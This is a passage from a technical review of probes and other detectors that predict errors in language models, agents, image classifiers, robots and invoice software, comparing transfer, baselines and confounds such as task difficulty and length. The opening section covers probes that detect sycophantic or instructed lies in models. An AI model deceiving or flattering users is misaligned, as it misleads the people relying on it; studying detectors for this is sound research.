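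For the other exception, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest before it made true or false statements. The user then expects falsehoods, so the labels are reversed and a true statement counts as a lie. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on the reversed labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

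The probe did pick up a relevant signal, since its AUROC was 0.28 and reversing its scores would give 0.72. Part of the failure follows from the definition of a lie. A detector of factual errors should flag a false statement whether or not the user expected it, so the reversed labels are wrong for predicting errors.

A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind, so one direction can work for all of them. This doesn't show that the direction would work on a new kind of truth, because every kind in the test was also in the training data.

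Ying and colleagues also explain why plain cosine similarity can make probes look less alike than they are. It gives every feature equal importance, although some hardly vary and so have little effect on the scores. Their alternative uses the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

The new measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposite. The new measure is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the first feature accounts for most of the variance in both scores.

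In their experiments, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, and plain cosine explained 56%. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) shows the same problem. Its probes transferred partially between two tasks (scores of 0.627 and 0.719) although their plain cosine was only 0.069. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found therefore do not prove that their tasks share no signal, but the measured losses in AUROC remain. The new measure also cannot predict transfer to an unlabelled task, because it requires a probe trained on that task.

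Further training can also change how well probes transfer. Statement probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the version trained to act as a chat assistant. A detector that transfers well may therefore need retesting after a model update.

### Why mixed training data gave different results

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that training probes on diverse data improves transfer. They supplied most of the answers to the model, taking wrong ones from multiple-choice options or having GPT-4 write convincing false ones. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task were 69% to 70% accurate on the same eight, which came from other kinds of task.

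Azizian and colleagues found that training on a mixture of tasks does not fix poor transfer, but their results are closer to those of Liu and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Even with a diverse training mixture, Liu and colleagues' logistic regression probe was 69% accurate, compared with 79% when they added training data from the eight test datasets. Liu and colleagues emphasized the improvement over a probe trained on one dataset, while Azizian and colleagues emphasized the loss relative to an in-domain probe. Both teams, like Ying and colleagues, got good results when the mixture included the target task.

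The number of training datasets and the source of the wrong answers could also matter. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets instead of six, which makes it more likely that one of them resembles the target. Supplied wrong answers may also be more alike across tasks than a model's own errors. No experiment here varies these two factors separately.

### How researchers make the labels

A probe may also fail to transfer because it learned a shortcut. If a model's wrong trivia answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe can do well on trivia by measuring length, then fail on a dataset where length is unrelated to correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to block such shortcuts by adding "True" or "False" after each of the model's own answers and training probes to predict whether that label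 was correct.

| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

They balanced the four combinations, so neither the length of an answer nor the added word predicts the label on its own. They trained all the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things, and HaluEval, another question set. The table gives the AUROCs of a small network trained on the balanced labels, the same kind of network trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels, and the best of three linear probes trained on the balanced labels.

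| Base model and test data | Network, balanced labels | Network, ordinary labels | Best linear probe, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.703 |
| Gemma-2-2b, PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.558 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 | 0.672 |

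Probes trained with balanced labels did better in five of the six tests. On TriviaQA, those trained with ordinary labels did better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if they were using shortcuts specific to that dataset. But the labels may not account for all of these differences. The probes with balanced labels read the added word and rank pairs of answers and words, while the others read the end of the answer and rank answers. The test sets also differ in size.

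Even with balancing, a network could learn a shortcut that combines length with the added word, such as that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may do something like this.

The same problem affects their comparison of simple and complex probes. Suppose one feature is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and another is 1 when the added word is "True" and −1 when it is "False". The label depends on the product of the two features, which a neural-network probe can compute but a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum, cannot. The neural-network probe's lead may come from the added word rather than from how the model represents correctness.

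Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, also studied models' own answers, but without the added word, and found the opposite. Across seven benchmarks, more complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. Probes did clearly worse outside the domain they were trained on, especially when the format changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Compressed features, such as measures of how much the hidden states vary, lost less performance in transfer than the raw hidden states did.

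Compressing the features can also stop a detector from transferring. Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's 2,304 features to the 16 directions with the most variation in the training data. On TriviaQA, AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.688, but on PopQA the compressed features no longer predicted errors. With 256 directions, the PopQA result was as good as with all the features. Someone who compresses features to need fewer labels, and tests only on the original task, would not notice that the detector had stopped transferring.

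Part of the difficulty with PopQA may come from its labels. Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification in 21.7% of its PopQA responses, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA, and the automatic matching counted these requests as errors. A probe trained on TriviaQA therefore had few examples of such requests labelled as errors.

### The labels that remain

Training a probe on diverse data can still require many labels. Liu and colleagues found that 10 examples from each of their 41 datasets worked about as well as 800 from each, so 410 labels could be enough to fit the probe. But they also used 100 labelled examples from each dataset to choose which parts of the model to read, which brings the total to 4,510. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) argues that gathering so many datasets takes substantial resources even with few examples from each. It proposes adding measures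 of output probability to the probe instead.

For a single task, labelling its own answers is probably cheaper than building a diverse training set. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for a useful in-domain probe. At 200 labels per task, 4,510 labels would cover about 22 tasks. A diverse training set is therefore worthwhile mainly when someone reuses it for many tasks, or when its labels are much cheaper, as they are for existing benchmarks with known answers.

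Srey and colleagues also trained probes on all seven benchmarks and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects, without using any labels from those texts. On average, the best of these probes were competitive with probes trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies. On some subjects, however, several performed close to chance.

A user can't tell whether a probe transfers to a new task without some labels from that task. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.70 measured on 50 right and 50 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.05. Those 100 labels would usually be enough to show that a transferred probe beats guessing, but not to tell 0.70 from 0.75. If only 10% of answers are wrong, finding 50 errors by random sampling takes about 500 labels. Guessed labels, as in HaloScope, or semantic entropy could replace some of the training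 labels, but not the labels used for this check.

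## Controls for output confidence and task difficulty

The shortcuts that stop a detector from transferring to a new dataset can also raise its AUROC on the original one, so a detector can score well without using any information about the particular error. It may only repeat the confidence already visible in the output, or give a low score to every answer to a hard question. It may also track the length of a text or the position within it. *The Illusion of Progress*, a 2025 re-evaluation of hallucination detection, found that false responses tend to be longer than true ones, and that length alone often matched or beat more complex detectors.

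Some benchmarks have the model read prewritten answers instead of writing its own, which gives detectors another shortcut because they can learn how the false answers were written. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) estimate in *PARALLAX* that this shortcut inflates AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used datasets. After controlling for it, they found that most established detectors fell to near chance, although two probes trained on hidden states still reached 0.91 on one benchmark.

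### A detector that knows only which task is harder

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, language models that work through a task in many steps, for example by editing and running code. In one example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. A detector ignores what happens in each run and uses the task's success rate as its confidence score.

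| Task | Score for every run | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |

The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easier task and the failure from the harder one, so the detector ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair wrongly. In the other 18, the success and failure come from the same task, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but within each task it is 0.5.

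In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same task,

AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

Here w is 0.18, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a w of about 0.0007 in a collection of 500 programming tasks with ten attempts each. If a detector began to rank runs perfectly within every task but still ranked runs from different tasks as before, its overall AUROC would rise by only about 0.00035. Most datasets have one answer per question, which makes w zero.

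Problem difficulty alone can match the published results for probes. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) scored 192,315 solutions to math problems by the share of the other solutions to the same problem that were correct. Most problems had only one other solution. This score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range that papers had reported for probes on hidden states during reasoning.

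A predictor that detects only how hard a question is can still help decide which questions to send to a person, though a predictor that reads only the question might be enough for that. Knowing the difficulty doesn't help someone choose between two answers to the same question or decide whether to stop a run halfway.

### What remains within a task

Bulut rebuilt a published probe that reads hidden states after four tokens of reasoning, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 solutions each. Its overall AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496, and it stayed at chance at every point tested up to token 512.

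Bulut trained a probe to ignore differences between problems by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training, which raised the AUROC within problems slightly, to 0.556 at token 32. The signal was concentrated in three problems. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so even this signal may partly reflect the model answering without working through the problem.

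Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested linear probes on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They read the last token's hidden state at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns by the agent. No task appeared in both training and test data. For comparison, they trained a length baseline on the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns.

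Within tasks, the probes' average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After a correction for multiple tests, only one combination of layer and turn was significantly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen. The length baseline beat the best Laguna probe in overall AUROC at all four points, by 0.029 to 0.093, but scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within tasks. Hidden states contained a lot of information about length and the task's software project, either of which could help a probe recognize hard tasks.

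These results don't rule out that early hidden states contain some information about a run's outcome. The Laguna test had an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC of about 0.554 within tasks, so it could have missed a smaller signal, such as 0.53. The signal may also grow as a run continues. In a separate collection of runs by Llama models, detectors that used visible behaviour improved from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. That is still far below the level needed in simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, where stopping doubtful runs saved enough computation to be worthwhile only once AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93.

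*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic questions, leaving out answers that had stated a conclusion by then. On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used token probabilities. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added facts about each question to the baseline, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. This stronger baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

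The probe still scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected more than difficulty. However, a simple classifier based on the text of the same 48 tokens achieved 75%. Much of the probe's signal seems to come from when an answer reaches its conclusion. In a larger set of pairs, the probe ranked 76% correctly when the wrong answer reached a conclusion first, and 52% otherwise. On school mathematics problems and on another version of the model, the same-question comparisons were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

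After controlling for task difficulty, the hidden layers' remaining signal about errors is therefore weak early in a run. Where the signal is stronger, a program given only the text can also detect it.

### Adding hidden states to a strong output baseline

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li and colleagues measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses all the other inputs. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the two cybersecurity tasks described earlier: answering multiple-choice questions and recalling catalogue identifiers, where only invented identifiers count as errors.

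Their baseline combines five sources of information:

- the identifier or letter that the model gave
- the form of the answer, such as its length
- the text of the answer or chosen option
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers
- the prompt

A logistic regression turns each source into a score, and another combines the five scores. The enlarged detector also uses a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states. Combining scores avoids a problem Kirin found in an earlier analysis, where compressing 24,576 hidden features together with a handful of output features left the output features with almost no weight. The "combined" probe in that analysis was in effect a probe on hidden states alone.

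| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

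Adding hidden states raised AUROC in every comparison, but least on the recall task, where hidden states alone did best. In that task, the identifier nearly determines whether the answer is an error. A detector that used only the identifiers had an AUROC of 0.9826 for Qwen. The same identifiers could appear in the training and test data, so this detector may have memorized which ones were invented. Li and colleagues could not test this by keeping the training and test identifiers separate, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the answers into one group.

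They also applied a stricter consistency check, because a combined baseline can do worse than one of its own parts, which makes any gain over it look too large. For Qwen on multiple choice, token probabilities and agreement alone scored 0.8256, slightly more than the full baseline. The check allows the baseline to fall at most 0.02 below any single source and requires the lower end of the gain's confidence interval to exceed 0.02. Only Llama on multiple choice passed. Qwen narrowly failed on multiple choice, where the lower end was 0.0189. Qwen could not have passed on recall, whatever its hidden states contained, because its baseline was only 0.0111 below a perfect score.

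The gain from hidden states depends heavily on the baseline. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues gave the baseline the whole explanation instead of only the chosen option, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, which still passed the stricter check. When they removed token probabilities and agreement from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its score dropped to 0.568 and the apparent gain rose to 0.257.

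Some of the gains on multiple-choice questions could still come from information about difficulty. The test included only one answer per question, so it did not compare answers to the same question. The baseline could estimate difficulty from the prompt's wording and from disagreement between repeated answers, but hidden states may allow a more accurate estimate.

### Locating the step where reasoning fails

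A probe that tracks the course of a solution should be able to show where the solution goes wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), using two Qwen3 models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They divided each solution into steps of at least 400 tokens. At about every second step, they had the model finish the solution 8 or 16 times and recorded how often it reached the right answer.

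They define the failing step as the first one from which this success rate stays at or below 0.1. If the rates after five steps are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0 and 0, the failing step is the fourth. Some wrong solutions have no such step, because the model had little chance of solving the problem from the start or because it could still have recovered at the end.

Failing steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that knows only the number of steps L:

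predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

The fraction f is fitted on other problems. With 13 steps and f = 0.75, the rule predicts step 9. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the failing step.

For the smaller model, a probe trained directly on the failing steps was correct for 46.3% of 2,289 solutions, while the length rule was correct for 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the larger model, a probe trained to predict the success rates was correct 42.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

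The smaller model's hidden states may still contain some information about the failing step, since averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings. The test also had technical weaknesses. It identified each failing step from only a few continuations, and it often took the hidden states from slightly earlier positions than intended.

Predicting whether the whole solution was wrong worked better. A probe trained on final correctness had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using eleven features of the visible text had 0.78 and 0.77. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a margin of 0.05 would be evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states, and neither difference was that large. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72 after they removed the effects of solution length, difficulty, problem source, and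 the length and format of the answer.

They also prove what such a probe estimates. It learns by giving every step of a solution the same label, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With unlimited data, the best possible probe outputs

g(h) = E[V | h]

where h is the hidden states so far and V is the chance that the model will reach the right answer from this point. If the hidden states keep all the relevant information in the text, g(h) equals V. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, the ideal output is 0.1 before the model has made any mistake. Training on correctness therefore rewards a probe for recognizing hard problems, and a low score need not mean that the solution has gone wrong yet.

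A second result is that the failing step depends on what happens later in the solution, so a probe given only the beginning cannot identify it exactly unless the beginning already determines it. This limit doesn't explain why the probe trained on failing steps did no better than the length rule, because that probe was given complete solutions.

### Controls in the image studies

Several of the earlier image studies controlled for output confidence. Chen and colleagues came closest to Li and colleagues' design, because they trained the same kinds of detector on the output probabilities alone. Shin and Kim measured how much information distances add to maximum softmax probability (MSP) and found that most distances largely repeat what MSP already provides. Joung and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues gave no MSP baseline.

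Difficulty is harder to control for with images. A frozen classifier normally gives the same answer to an image every time, so we can't compare right and wrong answers to the same image. The nearest equivalent is to compare images within a class, a source or a level of blur. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.73 overall but 0.5 within each group. It did outperform MSP, but a list of error rates by group would have given the same advantage without hidden features.

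Shin and Kim partly controlled for this by testing each type and severity of corruption separately, so CANARY could not score higher by detecting that some images were more heavily corrupted than others. It could still score higher by identifying classes with high error rates. Benkert and colleagues did not test the viewing planes of their CT scans separately. The image results above do not separate error prediction within a class from differences in error rates between classes.

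A minimal fair test would include these steps:

1. Freeze the base classifier and its answers. Keep all answers to a question, or all altered copies of an image, on the same side of the split between training and test data.
2. Train a baseline on everything available without hidden layers. For images, this includes all the class probabilities, the predicted class and the source. For language models, it includes token probabilities, length, the question and the answer's text.
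3. Add the hidden-layer score, using the same error labels, and report the gain with a confidence interval.
4. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, or images of the same class and source.
5. Read the features at a point that a user could identify at the time. A point 25% of the way through a run reveals the run's final length, which nobody knows while it is still going.

Comparing runs within the same question can require many labels. The 5,000 labelled Laguna runs included only 203 tasks with both a success and a failure, and only 142 of these were short enough for the probes. The comparison with the baseline should also use as many labels as a user would have, since a shortage may hurt the probe more than the baseline. Li and colleagues had about 1,750 labelled multiple-choice questions for each model, with 318 errors by Qwen and 328 by Llama, and did not test whether the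 gains hold with fewer labels.

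## Trials in small devices, pedestrian detection, robots and business software

These trials were experiments, and none involved an error detector in regular use. Researchers ran one detector on microcontrollers and tested three on physical robots. The other trials used simulations or recorded data.

### Microcontrollers

Microcontrollers are the cheap, low-power chips in sensors and household devices. They have too little memory for a large ensemble or a big store of training features. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, designed a detector for them that measures how well each layer's features follow from the layer before. SelfChecker also compares layers, but by the classes they suggest. SNAP-UQ works as follows:

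1. Choose two points in the network, one in the middle and one near the end.
2. At each point, compress the previous layer's features to between 32 and 128 numbers. From these, a small linear model predicts a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each of the next layer's d features.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual features aᵢ. The surprise is (1/d) Σ [(aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ]².
4. Average the surprise over the two points, and combine it with the classifier's own confidence to get an uncertainty between 0 and 1.

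If the model predicts 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an actual value of 2.5 adds 1 to the sum and a value of 3 adds 4. Noise or blur can disturb the step from one layer to the next even when maximum softmax probability stays high. Like other detectors that look for unusual features, SNAP-UQ can still miss a cat that the network processes as a typical dog.

The small models learn from features, without error labels. But Lamaakal and colleagues fit the formula in step 4 on a small labelled set of clean, corrupted and unfamiliar inputs. Someone with no such labels could rank answers by surprise alone. The standard training procedure also adjusts the base classifier along with the small models.

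The table gives AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers on a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs.

| Data | Softmax baseline | Best competing method | SNAP-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Spoken commands | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Part of the gain may come from merely recognizing which inputs are corrupted. The figures for spoken commands are also suspicious because all seven competing methods score exactly the same on this test as on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is unlikely for two different tasks.

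Lamaakal and colleagues measured the costs on two chips.

| Chip and data | Method | Program storage | Peak working memory | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | Plain classifier | 280 KB | 128 KB | 95 ms |
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | SNAP-UQ | 292 KB | 120 KB | 83 ms |
| Larger, CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 680 KB | 176 KB | 125 ms |
| Smaller, spoken commands | Plain classifier | 140 KB | 60 KB | 170 ms |
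| Smaller, spoken commands | SNAP-UQ | 118 KB | 51 KB | 113 ms |
| Smaller, spoken commands | Ensemble | 210 KB | 86 KB | 200 ms |

SNAP-UQ adds work to a classifier, so it cannot really make the classifier faster. The plain version also computes entropy and keeps some statistics, and Lamaakal and colleagues mention optimizations in compiling SNAP-UQ that may explain the rest of the difference in speed. Their estimate that SNAP-UQ usually adds less than 2% more computation and a few tens of kilobytes of storage is a better guide. Some of the measurements are also hard to accept. They report that SNAP-UQ used a peak of 85 KB of working memory on CIFAR-10 with the smaller chip, but the data sheet they cite for that chip lists only 64 KB.

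They also simulated a stream of increasingly corrupted inputs and measured how soon each method detected the drop in accuracy. On handwritten digits, the median delay was 24 frames for SNAP-UQ and 42 for the softmax baseline. All the inputs came from standard datasets, so the trial tested the chips but not the sensors or conditions of a real device.

### Missed pedestrians

A network that detects people in images can fail by returning nothing, which leaves no confidence score to check. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied this problem in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* using YOLOv8, a widely used network that draws boxes around objects. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it.

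The KGFP method compares YOLOv8's hidden-layer features with those of DINO, a separate vision model trained without labels on a broad range of images. YOLOv8 and DINO stay frozen while KGFP learns to turn each set of features into a list of 64 numbers. The cosine similarity of the two lists is the safety score, which training raises for safe images and lowers for unsafe ones.

With KGFP's threshold meant to reject 5% of safe images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images KGFP accepted, compared with 64.3% in the full set. KGFP doesn't find the people YOLOv8 misses, so a person or back-up system would still have to deal with the rejected images.

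Detectors that used only YOLOv8's features did little better than accepting every image. They measured how far an image's features were from those of safe training images, and raised the share of people found to at most 65.5%. Their AUROCs for separating safe from unsafe images were 0.525 to 0.543, compared with 0.929 for KGFP. Evidently, YOLOv8 can miss a person in an ordinary street scene without its features being unusual.

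This doesn't show that YOLOv8's features lack the information, because KGFP learned from labelled failures and these detectors did not, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. A small network trained on the same labels with only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so DINO is not enough by itself. A version of KGFP with a small network in place of the cosine reached 83.7%, so the cosine matters little. A network trained on the same labels with only YOLOv8's features would test whether they hold the information, but that comparison is missing.

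A baseline that counts the people in each image would be useful too. The test images contain four people on average, and YOLOv8 is more likely to miss someone in a crowded image, so KGFP may partly be detecting crowds.

Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the threshold fixed and changed the kind of image.

| Test images | All images accepted | Nearest neighbours in YOLOv8's features | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
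| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Average of six shifted sets | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

KGFP's advantage shrank from 20 percentage points to about 5. On sketches, the nearest-neighbour distance did better, probably because the unfamiliar inputs tended to be the ones on which the network failed. The measured average for new visual domains is 34.2%, although the paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for them as well.

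KGFP also used many labels, from about 57,700 training images. All the tests used recorded images. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure how much delay running a second large model adds, which would matter in a moving car.

### Why a robot's failure is not a classification error

A robot's policy, the network that turns camera images into movements, makes many decisions during a task. Each answer from a classifier is right or wrong by itself, but the error label for a robot usually records only whether the whole run succeeded. Each movement also changes the next camera image, so a small mistake can grow until the robot can't recover, or the robot can correct it and finish the task.

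A robot often has no single right movement. It can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but it may collide if it keeps switching between the two. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes this danger of conflicting actions. A failed run can therefore consist mostly of reasonable movements. The warning also has to come early enough for someone to act on it.

Robot failures are also harder to collect than a classifier's errors, because each one takes a whole run and may damage the robot or its surroundings.

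### Robots without examples of failure

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) designed FIPER, a detector they fit only to successful runs, using 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. It raises an alarm when two scores are high at the same time.

One score measures whether the policy's hidden-layer features are unfamiliar. A fixed network with random weights turns the features into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained on successful runs to reproduce that list. The two networks' lists differ more when the features are unlike those in the successful runs. The other score measures the entropy of many possible next movements that FIPER samples from the policy. Entropy is low if the movements fall into a few clear options, such as left or right, and high if they are scattered.

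Conformal prediction sets the two thresholds from the scores on successful runs. In its strict form, the method limits the share of new successful runs that set off an alarm, provided they resemble the runs used to set the thresholds.

Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on failed and successful runs) averaged 0.78. The output's entropy score alone reached 0.74, and the hidden-layer score alone reached 0.67, about the same as the best earlier methods (0.69). Most of the performance therefore came from the output, though adding the hidden features reduced false alarms. On the real robots, FIPER reached 0.85 for folding a rope and 0.96 for pushing a chair.

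FIPER caught 91% of failures but raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues set these thresholds with a rule that lacks the conformal guarantee. With a rule that has this guarantee, false alarms fell to 16%, and FIPER caught 72% of failures. For both FIPER and its competitors, they also chose the type of threshold and the time window that worked best across the test tasks, which required known failures even though the fitting did not.

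### Learning from failures on other tasks

A robot that follows written instructions will meet tasks for which nobody has recorded any runs. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a failure detector on successful and failed runs from some tasks and tested it on others. They used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. At each moment, a small network reads the model's last hidden layer and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The failure score is the running total of these numbers.

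A running total can reflect how long a run has lasted. One of the simulators stops when the robot succeeds but lets failed runs continue to a time limit, so run length alone would separate successes from failures perfectly. Length causes the same problem with language-model agents. Gu and colleagues therefore compared all runs of each task at the moment the shortest one ended.

In simulation, this version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.780 on unseen tasks. The best alternative, a nearest-neighbour distance that also used hidden features and known failures, scored 0.739. On the two models that provide output probabilities, SAFE scored 0.735 and 0.804, while the probabilities scored 0.538 and 0.694.

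On a real robot arm, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. The team collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. Every task had the same success rate, so a detector could not score well by recognizing the harder tasks. This makes the low score a better measure of what *SAFE* detects within a run, but the real tasks also differed more from one another than the simulated ones did.

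SAFE labels every moment of a failed run "failure", including those before anything went wrong. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train their detector to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one. The table gives balanced accuracies on another real robot arm.

| Tasks | SAFE, seen | SAFE, unseen | Hide-and-Seek, seen | Hide-and-Seek, unseen |
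|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cubes | 0.992 | 0.797 | 0.966 | 0.914 |
| Kitchen tasks | 0.784 | 0.878 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

SAFE was almost perfect on the cube tasks it had trained on, but its score fell by 0.195 on new ones. Hide-and-Seek transferred better, which suggests that some of this drop came from the way SAFE uses its labels, not from the hidden features. In simulation, Park, Li and colleagues also tested FIPER's entropy score alone. It reached 0.59 to 0.61 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.71 to 0.89 for Hide-and-Seek, so labelled failures helped even when they came from other tasks. These robots failed in more than a third of their real runs, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a robot that fails once in a thousand runs.

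### Warnings before a failure

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether a linear probe could recognize the last 15 steps before a simulated robot failed. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within failed runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.496 for a score based on how much the robot's movements changed when the image changed slightly.

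The high figure overstates how well the probe would predict new failures. The runs for fitting and testing had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the test cases were near copies of those used to fit the probe. The probe may also have learned to detect how far a run had progressed. Mahato and Ren date a failure to the time limit if no earlier sign of it appears, so late steps are more likely to count as warnings. They did not compare the probe with a predictor that uses only elapsed time.

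The same probe had an AUROC of 0.689 when the image was shifted instead of covered. Changing the colour caused no failures, so it could not test the detector.

Even the probe with the AUROC of 0.972 gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images. Some may have been justified, since the robot also fails in many of these runs. But false alarms are hard to avoid when the robot makes many decisions per run. A detector that starts a false alarm at 1% of steps will average three in a run of 300 steps. Mahato and Ren set the threshold on the same runs in which they counted the warnings, so new runs could produce more.

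### Invoices at Basware

The Finnish software company Basware uses neural networks to read invoices and has people check the doubtful ones. *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen, 2023) tests a better way to choose which invoices to check. For each item on an invoice, such as the total or the tax, six networks each produce a heatmap of where it is likely to be on the page. The error detector learns from differences between the six heatmaps, along with summary statistics, to predict whether the system has read all five of the most important items correctly.

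The detector uses the networks' output heatmaps, not their hidden layers. Kivimäki and colleagues considered an approach like Chen and colleagues' probes, but they didn't have the computing resources to handle such large internal features. The case is therefore evidence of what better error prediction is worth to a business, but it doesn't show what hidden features can add.

The new detector raised AUROC from 0.795 to 0.911. At the accuracy Basware required of automated invoices, the share the system could process without a person rose from 65.6% to 73.2%, which would cut manual checks by more than a fifth. The detector adds about 0.1 seconds of computing per invoice. The error rate among automated invoices would stay the same, but the number of errors would rise by about 12% because the system would accept more invoices.

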